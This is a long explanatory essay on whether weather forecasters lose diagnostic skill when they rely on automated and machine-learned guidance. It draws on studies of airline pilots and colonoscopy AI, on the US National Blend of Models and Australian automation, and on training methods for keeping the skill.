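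Snellman still favoured automated guidance. Many experienced forecasters had said in the 1950s that computers would never produce a decent forecast, and he wrote that they had turned out to be wrong. He estimated that guidance had become 10 to 20% better than purely manual forecasts, and that forecasters who worked with it improved on it by roughly another 10%. He wanted forecasters to use computers more actively, for example by running small local models, checking the guidance's recent errors and animating weather maps.

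Near the end of the paper, he wrote that he feared forecasters would lose the ability itself. He compared a forecaster who accepts guidance until a critical situation arises to an athlete who plays in big games without ever practising. He also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist who had helped to develop computer forecasting. Sawyer regretted that daily discussions of the weather map had ceased and wondered whether newer forecasters gained the same insight into the atmosphere, but neither man offered measurements of a loss of skill.

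Lance Bosart, an American professor of meteorology, renewed the warning in 2003, arguing that forecasters who routinely rely on models instead of thinking for themselves are at high risk of failing badly when the weather is unusual. If he is right, this reliance would make forecasts worse mainly in rare events and might hardly affect average scores.

Three years later, Stuart, Market and colleagues added a second cause in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*. The paper drew on a 2004 forum that attracted as many as 200 people. Forecasters had reported that producing graphics and text could take up more of their work than diagnosing the weather. The paper therefore distinguished experience in the mechanics of producing a forecast from experience in diagnosis. A forecaster could work for 20 years and gain mostly experience in the mechanics.

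One suggestion from these discussions was that meteorologists should become "forecast managers". Like airline pilots, they would let the system run, intervene at critical times, and return to their traditional role if the computers failed. That plan depends on forecasters keeping skills they would rarely use.

### How forecasters could lose the skill

As guidance improves, forecasters have less reason to diagnose the weather themselves before consulting the guidance. They can still see every day whether the forecast was right, but they mostly learn how good the guidance is. They learn about their own judgement only if they commit to a view first or depart from the guidance. With little practice and feedback, experienced forecasters gradually lose the ability to diagnose the weather, and newcomers never develop it. When the guidance eventually fails badly, there may be nobody on shift who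 recognises the failure. Bainbridge made the same general argument about process plants in 1983.

As guidance improves, forecasters can quickly lose experience of its failures. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster works 180 shifts a year and the guidance fails seriously once in 200 shifts, so the forecaster sees a serious failure about every 13 months. If the guidance improves until it fails only once in 600 shifts, the forecaster sees one about every 40 months.

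| | Failure once in 200 shifts | Failure once in 600 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures met per year | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Failures met in the first five years | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of meeting none in five years | 1% | 22% |

With the better guidance, more than one in five forecasters would work for five years without seeing it fail seriously. The others would typically see one or two failures, perhaps one in a snowstorm and one in fog, too few to learn much from.

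The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that forecasters diagnose the weather less as guidance improves. Whether they do depends on their habits. A forecaster who writes down a forecast before opening the guidance gets feedback on their own judgement 180 times a year, even if the guidance rarely fails. The risk of deskilling therefore depends on how forecasters use good guidance, and it could differ greatly between two offices with the same models.

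### Has anyone measured it?

No published study appears to have measured whether forecasters have become worse at diagnosing the weather. The claim that they have rests on testimony from experienced meteorologists and on comparisons with other jobs. The testimony has been consistent for decades. In Canadian Geographic's *Predicting the storm* (2012), David Sills, a severe-weather scientist at Environment Canada, recalled that trust in technology had threatened to erode forecasters' strengths in the 1970s, and he thought the threat remained. But senior people in many professions believe that their successors know less, and these meteorologists had an interest in keeping humans in the forecast process.

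Researchers could measure diagnostic skill directly by giving forecasters archived observations without any guidance, scoring their diagnoses, and repeating the test over many years with the same people and with new recruits. Without such tests from the 1970s, nobody can establish how good Snellman's colleagues were at diagnosis.

Routine verification can't show whether forecasters are losing skill. In the earlier temperature example, forecasters reduced the guidance's average error from 3.0 degrees to 2.7, for a value added of 10%. Suppose that years later the guidance has an average error of 2.0 degrees and forecasters reduce it to 1.9, for a value added of 5%. The forecasters may have lost skill, or the guidance may now avoid errors that they used to correct.

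Between 2001 and 2012, the lead of Weather Prediction Center forecasters over the GFS in heavy-rain forecasts hardly shrank, which is mild evidence against a general decline in skill. But the forecasters were also getting better guidance from other models, which could have hidden a decline.

### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) took away the automation in a simulator to see what 16 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 could still do. They tested hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, separately from cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

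The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows what control movements to make) switched off. When pilots flew an arrival this way, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 in 48 with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant.

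Pilots had more trouble with the cognitive tasks. None of them still practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer. When they had to do so, they strayed from an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet (1,428 m), compared with 732 feet (223 m) during the hand-flown arrivals. Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings for three instrument failures, and pilots had trouble recognising the failures without them.

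Attention may help to explain who kept the cognitive skills. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had strayed from the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while they used automation. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation.

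A larger study complicates the finding about hand-eye skills. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots with very different levels of practice and training flew a 45-minute approach and landing. Practice and training made a significant difference to their manual flying. Neither study tested its pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the evidence for a loss of skill in both is differences in current performance.

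Diagnosing the weather is cognitive work, so the more relevant of Casner's two results for forecasters is the one on cognitive skills, where pilots did worse. Keeping track of an aircraft's position resembles keeping a mental picture of the atmosphere, and noticing a faulty altimeter resembles noticing faulty guidance. But a pilot can often confirm that an instrument has failed by checking it against others, while a forecaster often can't tell which of several conflicting models is wrong. Pilots may also have to fly without automation, whereas forecasters will hardly ever have to predict next week's weather without a model. For forecasters, losing that ability therefore matters much less than losing the ability to catch a model's mistake.

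### Doctors who look for polyps

The most direct test of whether working with AI makes people worse without it comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In about the first three months after it arrived, the rate in examinations done without it was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

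The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they can hardly have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors sound more like Snellman's forecasters before the weekly rankings than like people who have lost an ability.

The software may not have caused the decline. A suspension of Poland's screening programme freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled after the software was introduced. The doctors' detection rate with the software on, 25.3%, was also lower than their rate before its introduction. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both rates, although the fall without AI remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced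 adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

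| Examinations without AI | Before AI | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Neither Norwegian change was significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would also suggest a lapse of attention. But the studies used different software and outcomes, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group had also gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

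Like these doctors, forecasters pick out faint patterns in images with an aid that is usually right. They use it on nearly every shift, so their situation is closer to the Polish study, in which AI was still in regular use, than to the Norwegian one. But forecasters get better feedback, because they usually find out within days what the weather did, while a doctor may never learn of a missed polyp. A few months of AI use also can't show the effect of using it for a whole career. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before their study began, so that study did not test Sawyer's worry about people who have the machine from the time they start learning the job.

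### Do forecasters still need the old skill?

Some old skills are obsolete, and losing them may do little harm. A forecaster who knew in 1985 how much to correct a model's rain forecasts has no use for that correction now that the model is gone. Forecasters have also gained knowledge. They had long struggled to predict thunderstorms in the Alberta foothills of the Rockies, where weather stations can be hundreds of kilometres apart. According to Canadian Geographic, scientists who drove through the area with instruments in 2008 found a narrow boundary between dry and moist air that can set off storms.

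Forecasts also kept improving during the decades when people warned that forecasters were losing their skill. Snellman predicted that forecast quality would suffer significantly if forecasters lost their place in the process or their motivation. Forecasters did come to rely more on guidance, but official forecasts of heavy rain, for example, were much better in 2012 than in 1993. The warning looks wrong so far about average accuracy.

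Forecasts can improve even while forecasters lose the skill to diagnose the weather. Suppose the guidance used to fail seriously once in 200 shifts and forecasters caught half of those failures, so the public received a seriously wrong forecast once in 400 shifts. If the guidance now fails once in 600 shifts and forecasters catch none of the failures, the public still receives fewer seriously wrong forecasts. Losing the skill completely would leave the public worse off only if forecasters had been catching more than two-thirds of the failures.

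But if forecasters had kept their skill and still caught half, the public would receive a seriously wrong forecast only once in 1,200 shifts. The loss of skill would therefore have made bad forecasts twice as common as they could have been, while the official record showed steady improvement. This calculation probably overstates the effect of losing skill, because the failures that remain in better guidance are likely to be harder to catch.

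Learned models came into use so recently that most forecasters who use them first trained with physics-based models. If learned guidance keeps people from developing diagnostic skill, the effect should appear first in new forecasters. Weather services could detect it only by testing new forecasters on cases without guidance and comparing them with today's experienced forecasters before that older group leaves the job.

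## What does the job become when forecasters stop editing grids?

Whether forecasters keep their ability to diagnose the weather depends partly on their daily work. For two decades, forecasters in US local offices have spent a large part of each shift editing grids, which means filling in and adjusting digital maps of temperature, wind, rain and other elements for the coming week. The National Weather Service is handing more of this work to an automated blend of models and wants forecasters to spend the time advising officials.

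### How grid editing works

Before the early 2000s, forecasters typed their forecasts. The main product was a short plain-English description of the next few days' weather across several counties, and typing speed limited how much an office could produce, as Glahn and Ruth explained in *The New Digital Forecast Database of the National Weather Service* (2003). With grid editing, forecasters enter the weather as numbers and software writes the text. They usually start with a model's output or the previous shift's forecast and change it where it looks wrong. For example, a forecaster might draw a line around a valley and lower its overnight temperatures by two degrees. The grid-editing system became operational in autumn 2003, according to Motta, White and colleagues in *Training for the NWS graphical Interactive Forecast Preparation System (IFPS)* (2004).

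The grids hold far more values than anyone could type. The plan in 2003 was for squares no more than 5 km across, with hourly values at first and values every three or six hours later in the week. An office covering an area 250 km on a side would have 2,500 squares at 5 km each. With ten weather elements, hourly values for three days and three-hourly values for four more, that makes 2.6 million numbers. Forecasters can adjust that many numbers only in bulk, and they also have to match neighbouring offices' grids along every border.

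The meteorologist Clifford Mass argued in 2003 that editing grids was a poor use of forecasters' time. Glahn had expected it to save time. According to the National Weather Service, he had wanted since the early 1990s to free forecasters from typing hundreds of text forecasts so that they could analyse hazardous weather. In *Comments on “Implementation and Refinement of Digital Forecasting Databases”* (Glahn, 2005), he added that local forecasters know their terrain and can supply detail that no automated or central system could then provide.

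Mass seems to have been right about time, since forecasters soon reported how much of their work went into graphics and text. Just and Foley (2020) report in *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted the same editing software, and that managers in its New South Wales office worried about the extra workload of editing seven days of grids. Beyond the first few days, automated forecasts on the same grid were more accurate than forecasters even at remote western sites, although Glahn's argument about terrain was reasonable in principle.

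### The National Blend of Models

Each of the 122 US offices had its own editing tools and preferred models, so the national map showed abrupt steps where the offices' areas met. In 2008 the Weather Service's Central Region, which has 38 offices, asked a team of managers and union representatives to deal with the problem. The team found that many offices were not following the existing policy for days four to seven. It cited Mass and Baars's work on consensus forecasts and recommended looking into a blend of models for those days. The Weather Service later developed the National Blend of Models for the whole country, with money Congress provided after Hurricane Sandy.

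*An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026) describes how the Blend combines forecasts from different models. For temperature, wind speed and cloud, a program compares each model's forecasts, generally from the past 60 to 120 days, with an analysis of the observed weather. It corrects each model's current forecast for its past errors and gives more weight to the models that have done well at the same lead time. No reliable analysis exists for visibility or the chance of rain, so forecasters and researchers chose fixed weights for them, which Manikin and Rudack call "very subjective".

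Version 5.0 of the Blend, scheduled for April 2026, adds two learned models, AIFS and AIGFS, to the inputs. Local forecasters who accept the Blend will therefore rely partly on learned models, as hurricane forecasters do when they stay near the consensus.

The National Blend of Models is now the official gridded forecast for days four to seven in the contiguous United States. The Weather Prediction Center makes only minor edits, in consultation with local offices, and Alaska is to follow soon. For the first three days, local offices still edit the Blend themselves, but the Weather Service plans to pursue a national process for those days too. *Use of National Blend of Models for Forecast Consistency* (Wolyn, 2020) describes the aim as a good initial forecast that offices adjust when a change matters to the forecast's message. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often offices make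 such changes.

Forecasters have good reason to change the Blend's forecast when they know how it fails. In the first heatwave of the season, its corrections still reflect errors from late winter and spring. If the models ran two degrees too cool in those months, the Blend adds two degrees to a forecast high of 38°C that may already have been right. In one snowstorm, the version before 5.0 gave a single snowfall figure above the 99th percentile of its range of possible amounts at 777 of 8,309 sites, or 9%. The developers have since changed the method so that most single figures come from the same range as the probabilities.

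Many forecasters worry that a blend averages out extremes. Just and Foley reply that if the models agree on a high-impact event, the blend will show it. That is true only if the models also agree on where it will happen. Suppose five models each predict 100 mm of rain in a different one of five counties and none in the other four. All five predict an extreme event, yet their average is 20 mm in every county. The Blend's probabilities can still show the risk of extreme rain, but somebody has to notice it and explain it to the counties.

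### Australia's standard process

Australia went further with standardisation than the United States had by 2020. In 2012 meteorologists in New South Wales wrote a program called FirstCutForecast, which fills the grids from a bias-corrected blend of model forecasts in a fixed series of steps. Forecasters there began running it for days five to seven, and changed the result only when the likely effect on the community gave them a strong reason. Most other offices hardly used it. Early versions could not produce thunderstorms, fog or frost, and forecasters disliked that blending blurs weather features when the models differ.

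The Bureau then compared the program's output with the official forecasts and found them broadly similar in quality. In many cases, forecasts based on the blend were steadier from one issue to the next. In 2018 and 2019 the Bureau made the program standard across the country for days three to seven. Forecasters may intervene where the program has a known weakness and the weather would significantly affect the community, and they record when and why they do. If the Bureau scored those interventions, it would learn how often its forecasters override the blend and how often they are right to do so.

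Australian and American forecasters have found the change hard. Some feel they are being "automated out of a job" or giving up the work that drew them to meteorology. Just and Foley answer that officials need forecasters' advice more than ever. But workload was the original motive in New South Wales, as it was when Canada's Winnipeg office automated its longer-range forecasts. A service that automates because its forecasters are short of time may not free up any time for advice.

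### What officials need from a forecaster

Decision support means advising emergency managers and other officials on what the weather means for their decisions. Louis Uccellini, then director of the Weather Service, told The Business of Government that forecasters had long been taught that their job ended when they issued a forecast or warning. Uccellini and Ten Hoeve (2019), in *Evolving the National Weather Service to Build a Weather-Ready Nation*, argue that accurate and timely forecasts are necessary but not enough to save lives and property, and that the agency must also connect its forecasts directly to officials' decisions.

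A transit official deciding whether to close a subway needs to know how likely a crippling snowfall is, when it would start and how soon the forecast might change. A map with one snow amount for each square shows none of this. Before the storm of January 2015, a forecaster could have told New York officials that closing the subway was a sensible precaution against a storm that might well miss the city. Emergency managers seem to want this kind of explanation, judging by how highly they rated forecasters' written discussions in the ProbSevere trials.

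*Impact-Based Decision Support Services and the Socioeconomic Impacts of Winter Storms* also measures the benefit of decision support in New York, by comparing the blizzard of December 2010 with a similar storm in January 2016. The Weather Service adopted a formal approach to decision support in 2011, between the two storms. The comparison indicates that decision support, together with the precautions officials took, reduced flight cancellations and helped ground transport recover faster. Power cuts also affected fewer customers and ended sooner.

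Two storms are too few to show that the advice caused the improvement. New York got little warning of the 2010 blizzard, so a forecast with more notice in 2016 could have produced some of the same benefits without any briefings. The city also had five years to learn from its poor response. ERG's *Estimating the Value of National Weather Service Impact-Based Decision Support Services* raises the more general difficulty that the Weather Service only supplies information. Any benefit depends on what officials do with it and on what they would have done anyway.

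Some of this advice can also come from a program. Juhana Hyrkkänen of the Finnish Meteorological Institute told Meteorological Technology International in 2022 that before a storm his department predicts how many rescue tasks there will be and how many households will lose power. Emergency services and electricity companies use the figures to decide where to send crews. The predictions come from machine learning on records of past storms, and Hyrkkänen said they are only as good as those records. A forecaster can still judge whether the coming storm resembles the ones on record, but that requires diagnosis.

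### Fewer and newer staff

The Weather Service lost many of its forecasters while making this change. About 564 of its 4,369 employees, or 13%, left between January and April 2025, according to a Commerce Department report cited in EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026). Agency leaders said some forecast offices could not keep up 24-hour coverage. The employees' union puts the loss at about 600, most of them experienced people who took early retirement, as reported in CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*.

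The government later authorised 450 new hires, and more than 300 had started by late June 2026, many of them in entry-level jobs. Earlier that month, the agency still had over 300 fewer people than at the start of 2025, according to *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026). Even if the agency filled every position, it would be replacing experienced forecasters with beginners. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired from NOAA in 2025, told CBS News that new forecasters normally work beside experienced ones who can train them.

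The staff losses probably reduced the time forecasters have for analysis in the worst-affected offices, though no study appears to have measured this. Neighbouring offices have been covering for short-staffed ones, so some forecasters have a larger area to watch and weather they know less well. Offices have also launched fewer weather balloons, which leaves forecasters with fewer measurements to check the models against.

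Alaska may be the hardest case. Rick Thoman, a climate specialist who forecast there for three decades, told CBS News that the state has no school of meteorology, that newcomers have to learn its weather on the job, and that no "old-timers" are left to help them. The Blend is about to become the official forecast there for days four to seven, so it will take over part of the routine work while these newcomers are still learning. It may well produce better forecasts than an inexperienced team would, but the newcomers will have fewer chances to learn where it goes wrong in Alaska.

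It isn't clear that forecasts have become worse so far. Harvey reports that tornadoes surprised forecasters in Michigan and Kansas in the spring of 2026, but also that experts thought forecasts of the deadly Texas floods in July 2025 were accurate. The complaint in Michigan was that the Weather Service had issued no tornado watch. A national centre issues those watches, so the case is weak evidence of how local offices divide their time.

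The agency is meanwhile creating jobs outside the local offices. *Physical Scientist/Hydrologist/Meteorologist*, a job notice from September 2026, advertised ten posts in "Sector Operations Centers". Seven of the nine locations are state capitals, which suggests the new staff will work closely with state officials. If so, officials may start getting some of their advice from people who don't prepare the local forecast.

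### Does dropping the edits free time for diagnosis?

The time forecasters save on editing can easily be lost to staff cuts or other work. In an invented example, an office has 100 hours of forecasters' time and spends 25 on editing grids, 30 on advising officials and 45 on analysing the weather. Accepting the Blend cuts editing to 5 hours and frees 20. If the office then loses 13% of its staff, it loses 13 of those 20 hours. If requests for advice also grow by a quarter, they take another 7.5 hours, leaving slightly less time for analysis than before. Glahn and Ruth had earlier expected automatic text to give forecasters more time for science, but grid editing took up that time.

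Whether forecasters lose useful practice depends on which edits they stop making. Smoothing the forecast where it meets the neighboring office's grid teaches them little about the atmosphere. Deciding whether a valley will be two degrees colder than the guidance teaches them more, because they have to judge cloud and wind and can check their answer against the thermometer the next morning.

The case for giving up the edits is stronger for days four to seven than for the first day or two. At the longer range, forecasters have few observations to help them predict the outcome and mostly choose between models, so they lose little practice in diagnosis if they stop editing. In the first day or two, they can check their understanding of the weather against radar, satellite images and surface reports, and many officials have to act then. Just and Foley expected forecasters to keep intervening in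 the first 24 to 36 hours and to use some of the time saved to add detail there. The American plan for a national process in the first three days is therefore a much bigger change than the one already made for later days, and good average scores are not enough to justify it.

Advising officials could replace some of the lost practice. An emergency manager who asks why the snow will start at noon rather than at six makes the forecaster work out the reason. But a forecaster can also just read the Blend's probabilities aloud. An official who hears a forecaster present the Blend confidently may trust it more than a map, even if the forecaster hasn't checked it.

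New South Wales used the standard process for about six years before Australia's other regional offices had to, so the Bureau of Meteorology had a good opportunity to compare how well forecasters in the two groups handled short-range forecasts and warnings. Just and Foley describe how the quality of the automated forecasts compared with the official ones, but they do not measure how much time the process freed or what forecasters did with it.

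## How can forecasting skill be taught and kept?

If accepting an automated blend leaves forecasters with less practice in diagnosis, weather services have to provide that practice in other ways. More years on the job are not enough, since some long-serving forecasters still only follow procedures. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that people develop sound intuition only if the same signs regularly precede the same events and they get long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgement and Klein had mostly studied experts who judge well, which makes their agreement somewhat more convincing. People's confidence in their intuition is a poor guide to whether it is sound.

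### Which forecasts people can learn to make

The table applies these conditions to some common tasks. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Forecast | Regular cues for a person to use | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's high temperature | Good | Clear, next day |
| Fog at a familiar airport | Good | Clear, next morning |
| Large hail within the hour | Partial | Fast, but patchy where few people live |
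| Heavy snow in two days | Partial | Clear, but only a few cases a year |
| Temperature in six days | Weak | Clear, but slow |
| Failure of a learned model | Mostly unknown | Rare, and retraining can change the pattern |

Kahneman and Klein cite research showing that forecasters are better at routine forecasts of temperature and rain than at forecasts of hail. They consider such uneven expertise normal in most professions. It can make people overconfident, because a forecaster who is rightly sure about tomorrow's temperature may feel just as sure about hail.

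Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread the infection and made his hunches come true. A warning office has a milder form of this problem if it mainly phones the towns it warned to ask about damage, because it will hear about hail it forecast but seldom about hail it missed.

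### Drawing the map by hand

In hand analysis, the forecaster draws lines of equal pressure, then the fronts, on a map of station reports. This makes the forecaster look at every report, including any that don't fit the pattern. The forecaster can then get feedback within minutes by comparing the drawing with a colleague's or with the computer's analysis.

Drawing weather maps by hand is useful preparation for working with learned models. ECMWF's learned and physics-based ensembles start from the same analysis, so a misplaced low in it can make both forecasts worse, and a forecaster who has just drawn the map is more likely to notice the error. The airline pilots whose minds wandered less also kept their cognitive skills better, which indirectly supports any exercise that holds a forecaster's attention. An instructor could test hand analysis directly by having half a class draw maps while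 the other half studies finished ones, then asking both groups to find errors planted in new maps.

### Forecasting before seeing the guidance

A forecaster can practise diagnosis on an ordinary shift by making a forecast before opening the guidance. They choose one element at one place, such as tomorrow's high temperature at the airport, and use only observations to write down a number and a one-line reason. They then open the guidance, record its number beside their own, and decide on the final forecast. The next day, they add the observed value. The first forecast is never fully independent, because the forecaster remembers yesterday's model runs and has talked to the previous shift.

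Here is an invented scoring sheet for six days, in degrees Celsius:

| Day | First forecast | Guidance | Final forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

The average error is 1.5 degrees for the first forecasts and 1.3 for both the guidance and the final forecasts, so the forecaster's value added is zero. On day 6 the forecaster lowered the guidance by a degree and halved its error, but the same change on day 3 made a correct forecast wrong by a degree. On days 2 and 5 the first forecast was correct, but the forecaster changed it.

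The sheet can also measure how far the forecaster moved towards the guidance:

weight used = Σ (guidance − first) × (final − first) / Σ (guidance − first)²

Repeating the calculation with the observed value in place of the final forecast gives the weight that would have produced the smallest squared error. Here the forecaster used a weight of 0.87, but the best weight was 0.53, which would have cut the mean squared error by almost half. A weight that stays above the best one is a sign of over-reliance, and a weight that stays below it is a sign of too little trust in the guidance.

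Six days are far too few to conclude this, since without day 5 the best weight would be 0.74. A forecaster needs months of entries, and even more to see whether the best weight differs in fog or snow. If the best weight is close to 1, the first forecast adds almost nothing to the official one, but making it is still practice.

Experimental evidence from outside forecasting suggests that this kind of routine reduces over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed results from 199 people recruited online. For each photographed meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI advised them but picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the advice,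 or click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, participants who were immediately shown its advice picked the right ingredient to replace 8% of the time. With the three designs that made people think first, the figure was 27%, and the share who followed the wrong advice fell from 64% to 48%. People without AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals, so these designs removed only part of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding before seeing the advice may work no better than a short delay.

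Across all the meals, the designs made no significant difference to accuracy, so participants who had to think first must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Similarly, forecasters with good guidance might make fewer serious errors on the rare days when it is wrong, but needlessly change a few more good forecasts.

Participants also rated the system as more complex when it made them think first, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked it slightly less, but those differences were not significant. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so forecasters' annoyance alone isn't a good reason for a weather service to drop the routine. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong. If forecasters are similar,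 the routine may help disengaged forecasters least, even though they need it most.

### Practising on archived storms

A simulator can expose forecasters to many rare storms in a short time. The University of Oklahoma's *Warning Decision Training Division* (2025) describes how new US forecasters complete 60 hours of online training and then attend workshops on a simulator, which replays real events at their original speed in the software that forecasters use on shift. In some exercises, instructors score the trainees and discuss the results with them straight away. The division has trained 455 newly hired forecasters in warning operations since 2021. These figures come from the trainers themselves and don't measure whether warnings improved.

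Simulation fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. A forecaster may wait years to see good guidance fail badly, while a two-day workshop could present six failures. The workshop also needs cases in which the guidance was right, and trainees shouldn't know in advance which are which. Otherwise they may simply learn to override the guidance. Instructors should also explain that failures are much rarer on real shifts.

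Trainers need to choose storms with extra care when a replay includes a learned model. ECMWF trained the current version of its learned ensemble on data up to 2024, so a replay of a 2023 storm would show how the model handles weather from its training data, and forecasters could come away trusting it too much. Storms from 2025 onwards are a fairer test, but there are still few of them.

### Reviews and contests

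A forecaster who reviews their own forecasts needs a rule for choosing cases, such as every tenth shift plus every day they changed the guidance by more than three degrees. Without a rule, people mostly choose their worst and best forecasts, because those are the ones they remember. The review starts from what the forecaster wrote at the time, because knowing the outcome changes their memory of what they expected. The US training division also runs *Storm of the Month* webinars, where forecasters share lessons from a single event or topic, according to the National Weather Service. These spread useful experience, but memorable storms are a poor sample of how forecasters usually perform.

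Kahneman and Klein recommend a "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has failed and take two minutes to write down all the reasons. Everyone then reads out a reason, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for junior staff to voice doubts. Before a big snowstorm, a team could imagine that the city had received 20 cm of snow instead of the forecast 60 cm. Someone would probably write that the storm had passed further offshore, and the team could then check how many ensemble members predicted that.

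In a forecasting contest, everyone predicts the same few quantities for the same place by the same deadline, and the organisers publish the scores the next day. The scores give forecasters prompt feedback and let them compare themselves with their colleagues and with the guidance. Snellman's weekly rankings were much like a contest between offices, though they probably made forecasters try harder rather than teaching them anything new.

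Contests can also reward people for forecasting something other than what they think is most likely. If 30 people forecast 20°C because the guidance predicts it, someone who cares only about winning may forecast 23°C, since being right along with everyone else wouldn't put them ahead. Organisers can reduce this incentive by scoring every day of a long season and reporting how much each person improved on the guidance, instead of just naming a winner.

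### Recording what experts know

Kahneman and Klein describe how researchers successfully recorded the knowledge of experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital, and the researchers then used the findings to develop a training programme. The programme spread widely among nurses, though that alone doesn't show that new nurses detected infections sooner.

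Weather services can record forecasters' knowledge with the same kind of interview, with the advantage that they can check many of the rules against archived observations. If a retiring forecaster says that fog clears late when the wind is from the east, a colleague can check the records of several hundred foggy mornings. A rule that passes can go into training and perhaps into the automated guidance. Corrections for a particular model need a date and version number, because they can make forecasts worse when the model changes.

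The work is urgent where experienced staff are leaving, as in Alaska, but it is slow. A written rule can't replace practice, because a newcomer still has to learn to recognise when the rule applies.

### What forecasters learn about learned models

ECMWF ran three one-hour webinars for working forecasters in November 2025. In the first, Hemingway, Moldovan and Vučković explained how AIFS learns and where to find its charts (*Discover Machine Learning Models for Operational Forecasters*, 2025). The third compared learned and physics-based forecasts of particular events (CEOS, *Machine Learning for operational forecasters*, 2025).

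The second webinar dealt most directly with how far forecasters should trust the models. Plumridge and Haiden (2025), in *What you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models*, questioned whether a more detailed map also contains more information. This warning is useful because testbed participants in 2024 may have preferred the GFS for its detail. They also pointed out that a model can reduce its typical wind error by forecasting winds that are too light. A forecaster who looked only at the error score could conclude that the model forecast wind well and then miss a gale.

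Plumridge and Haiden also report that the learned ensemble's skill for daily rain was about 15% higher than the physics-based ensemble's, but that this gain was only about 3% of the range from no skill to a perfect forecast. On a scale where 0 is no skill and 1 is a perfect forecast, a rise from 0.20 to 0.23, for example, would match both figures.

Such details go out of date quickly. ECMWF replaced both learned models with version 2 six months after the webinars, so forecasters need to learn how to check a model's known problems as well as learning its current ones.

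A longer programme, which the German university KIT and Wageningen University developed for an ECMWF-supported project, runs from March to December 2026. According to KIT's *Training for a new era in weather and climate prediction*, it aims to help scientists, forecasters and developers use learned methods critically. Participants work with AIFS in interactive notebooks, and the third and final course began on 5 October (ECMWF, 2026). Running a model teaches people a lot about how it behaves but doesn't give them practice in deciding whether to trust its forecasts when they have a deadline to meet.

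In the United States, Redmon listed "comprehensive operational training" among the things NOAA needed to bring learned models into operations. In January 2026, a month after NOAA's first learned models entered service, the agency held a short course in Houston where participants ran such models themselves. NOAA's *Advancing Weather Prediction with AI* (2026) lists students, researchers, NOAA scientists and people from private companies as the audience. The Warning Decision Training Division's public course list covers radar and warning decisions and includes no course on learned models. But the division specialises in forecasting storms minutes to hours ahead, where global models matter less, and forecasters may have other courses on the agency's internal system.

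Meteorological Technology International reports that China's weather service has launched an international course on using AI for early warnings. The course supports a World Meteorological Organization initiative to extend warning systems to everyone.

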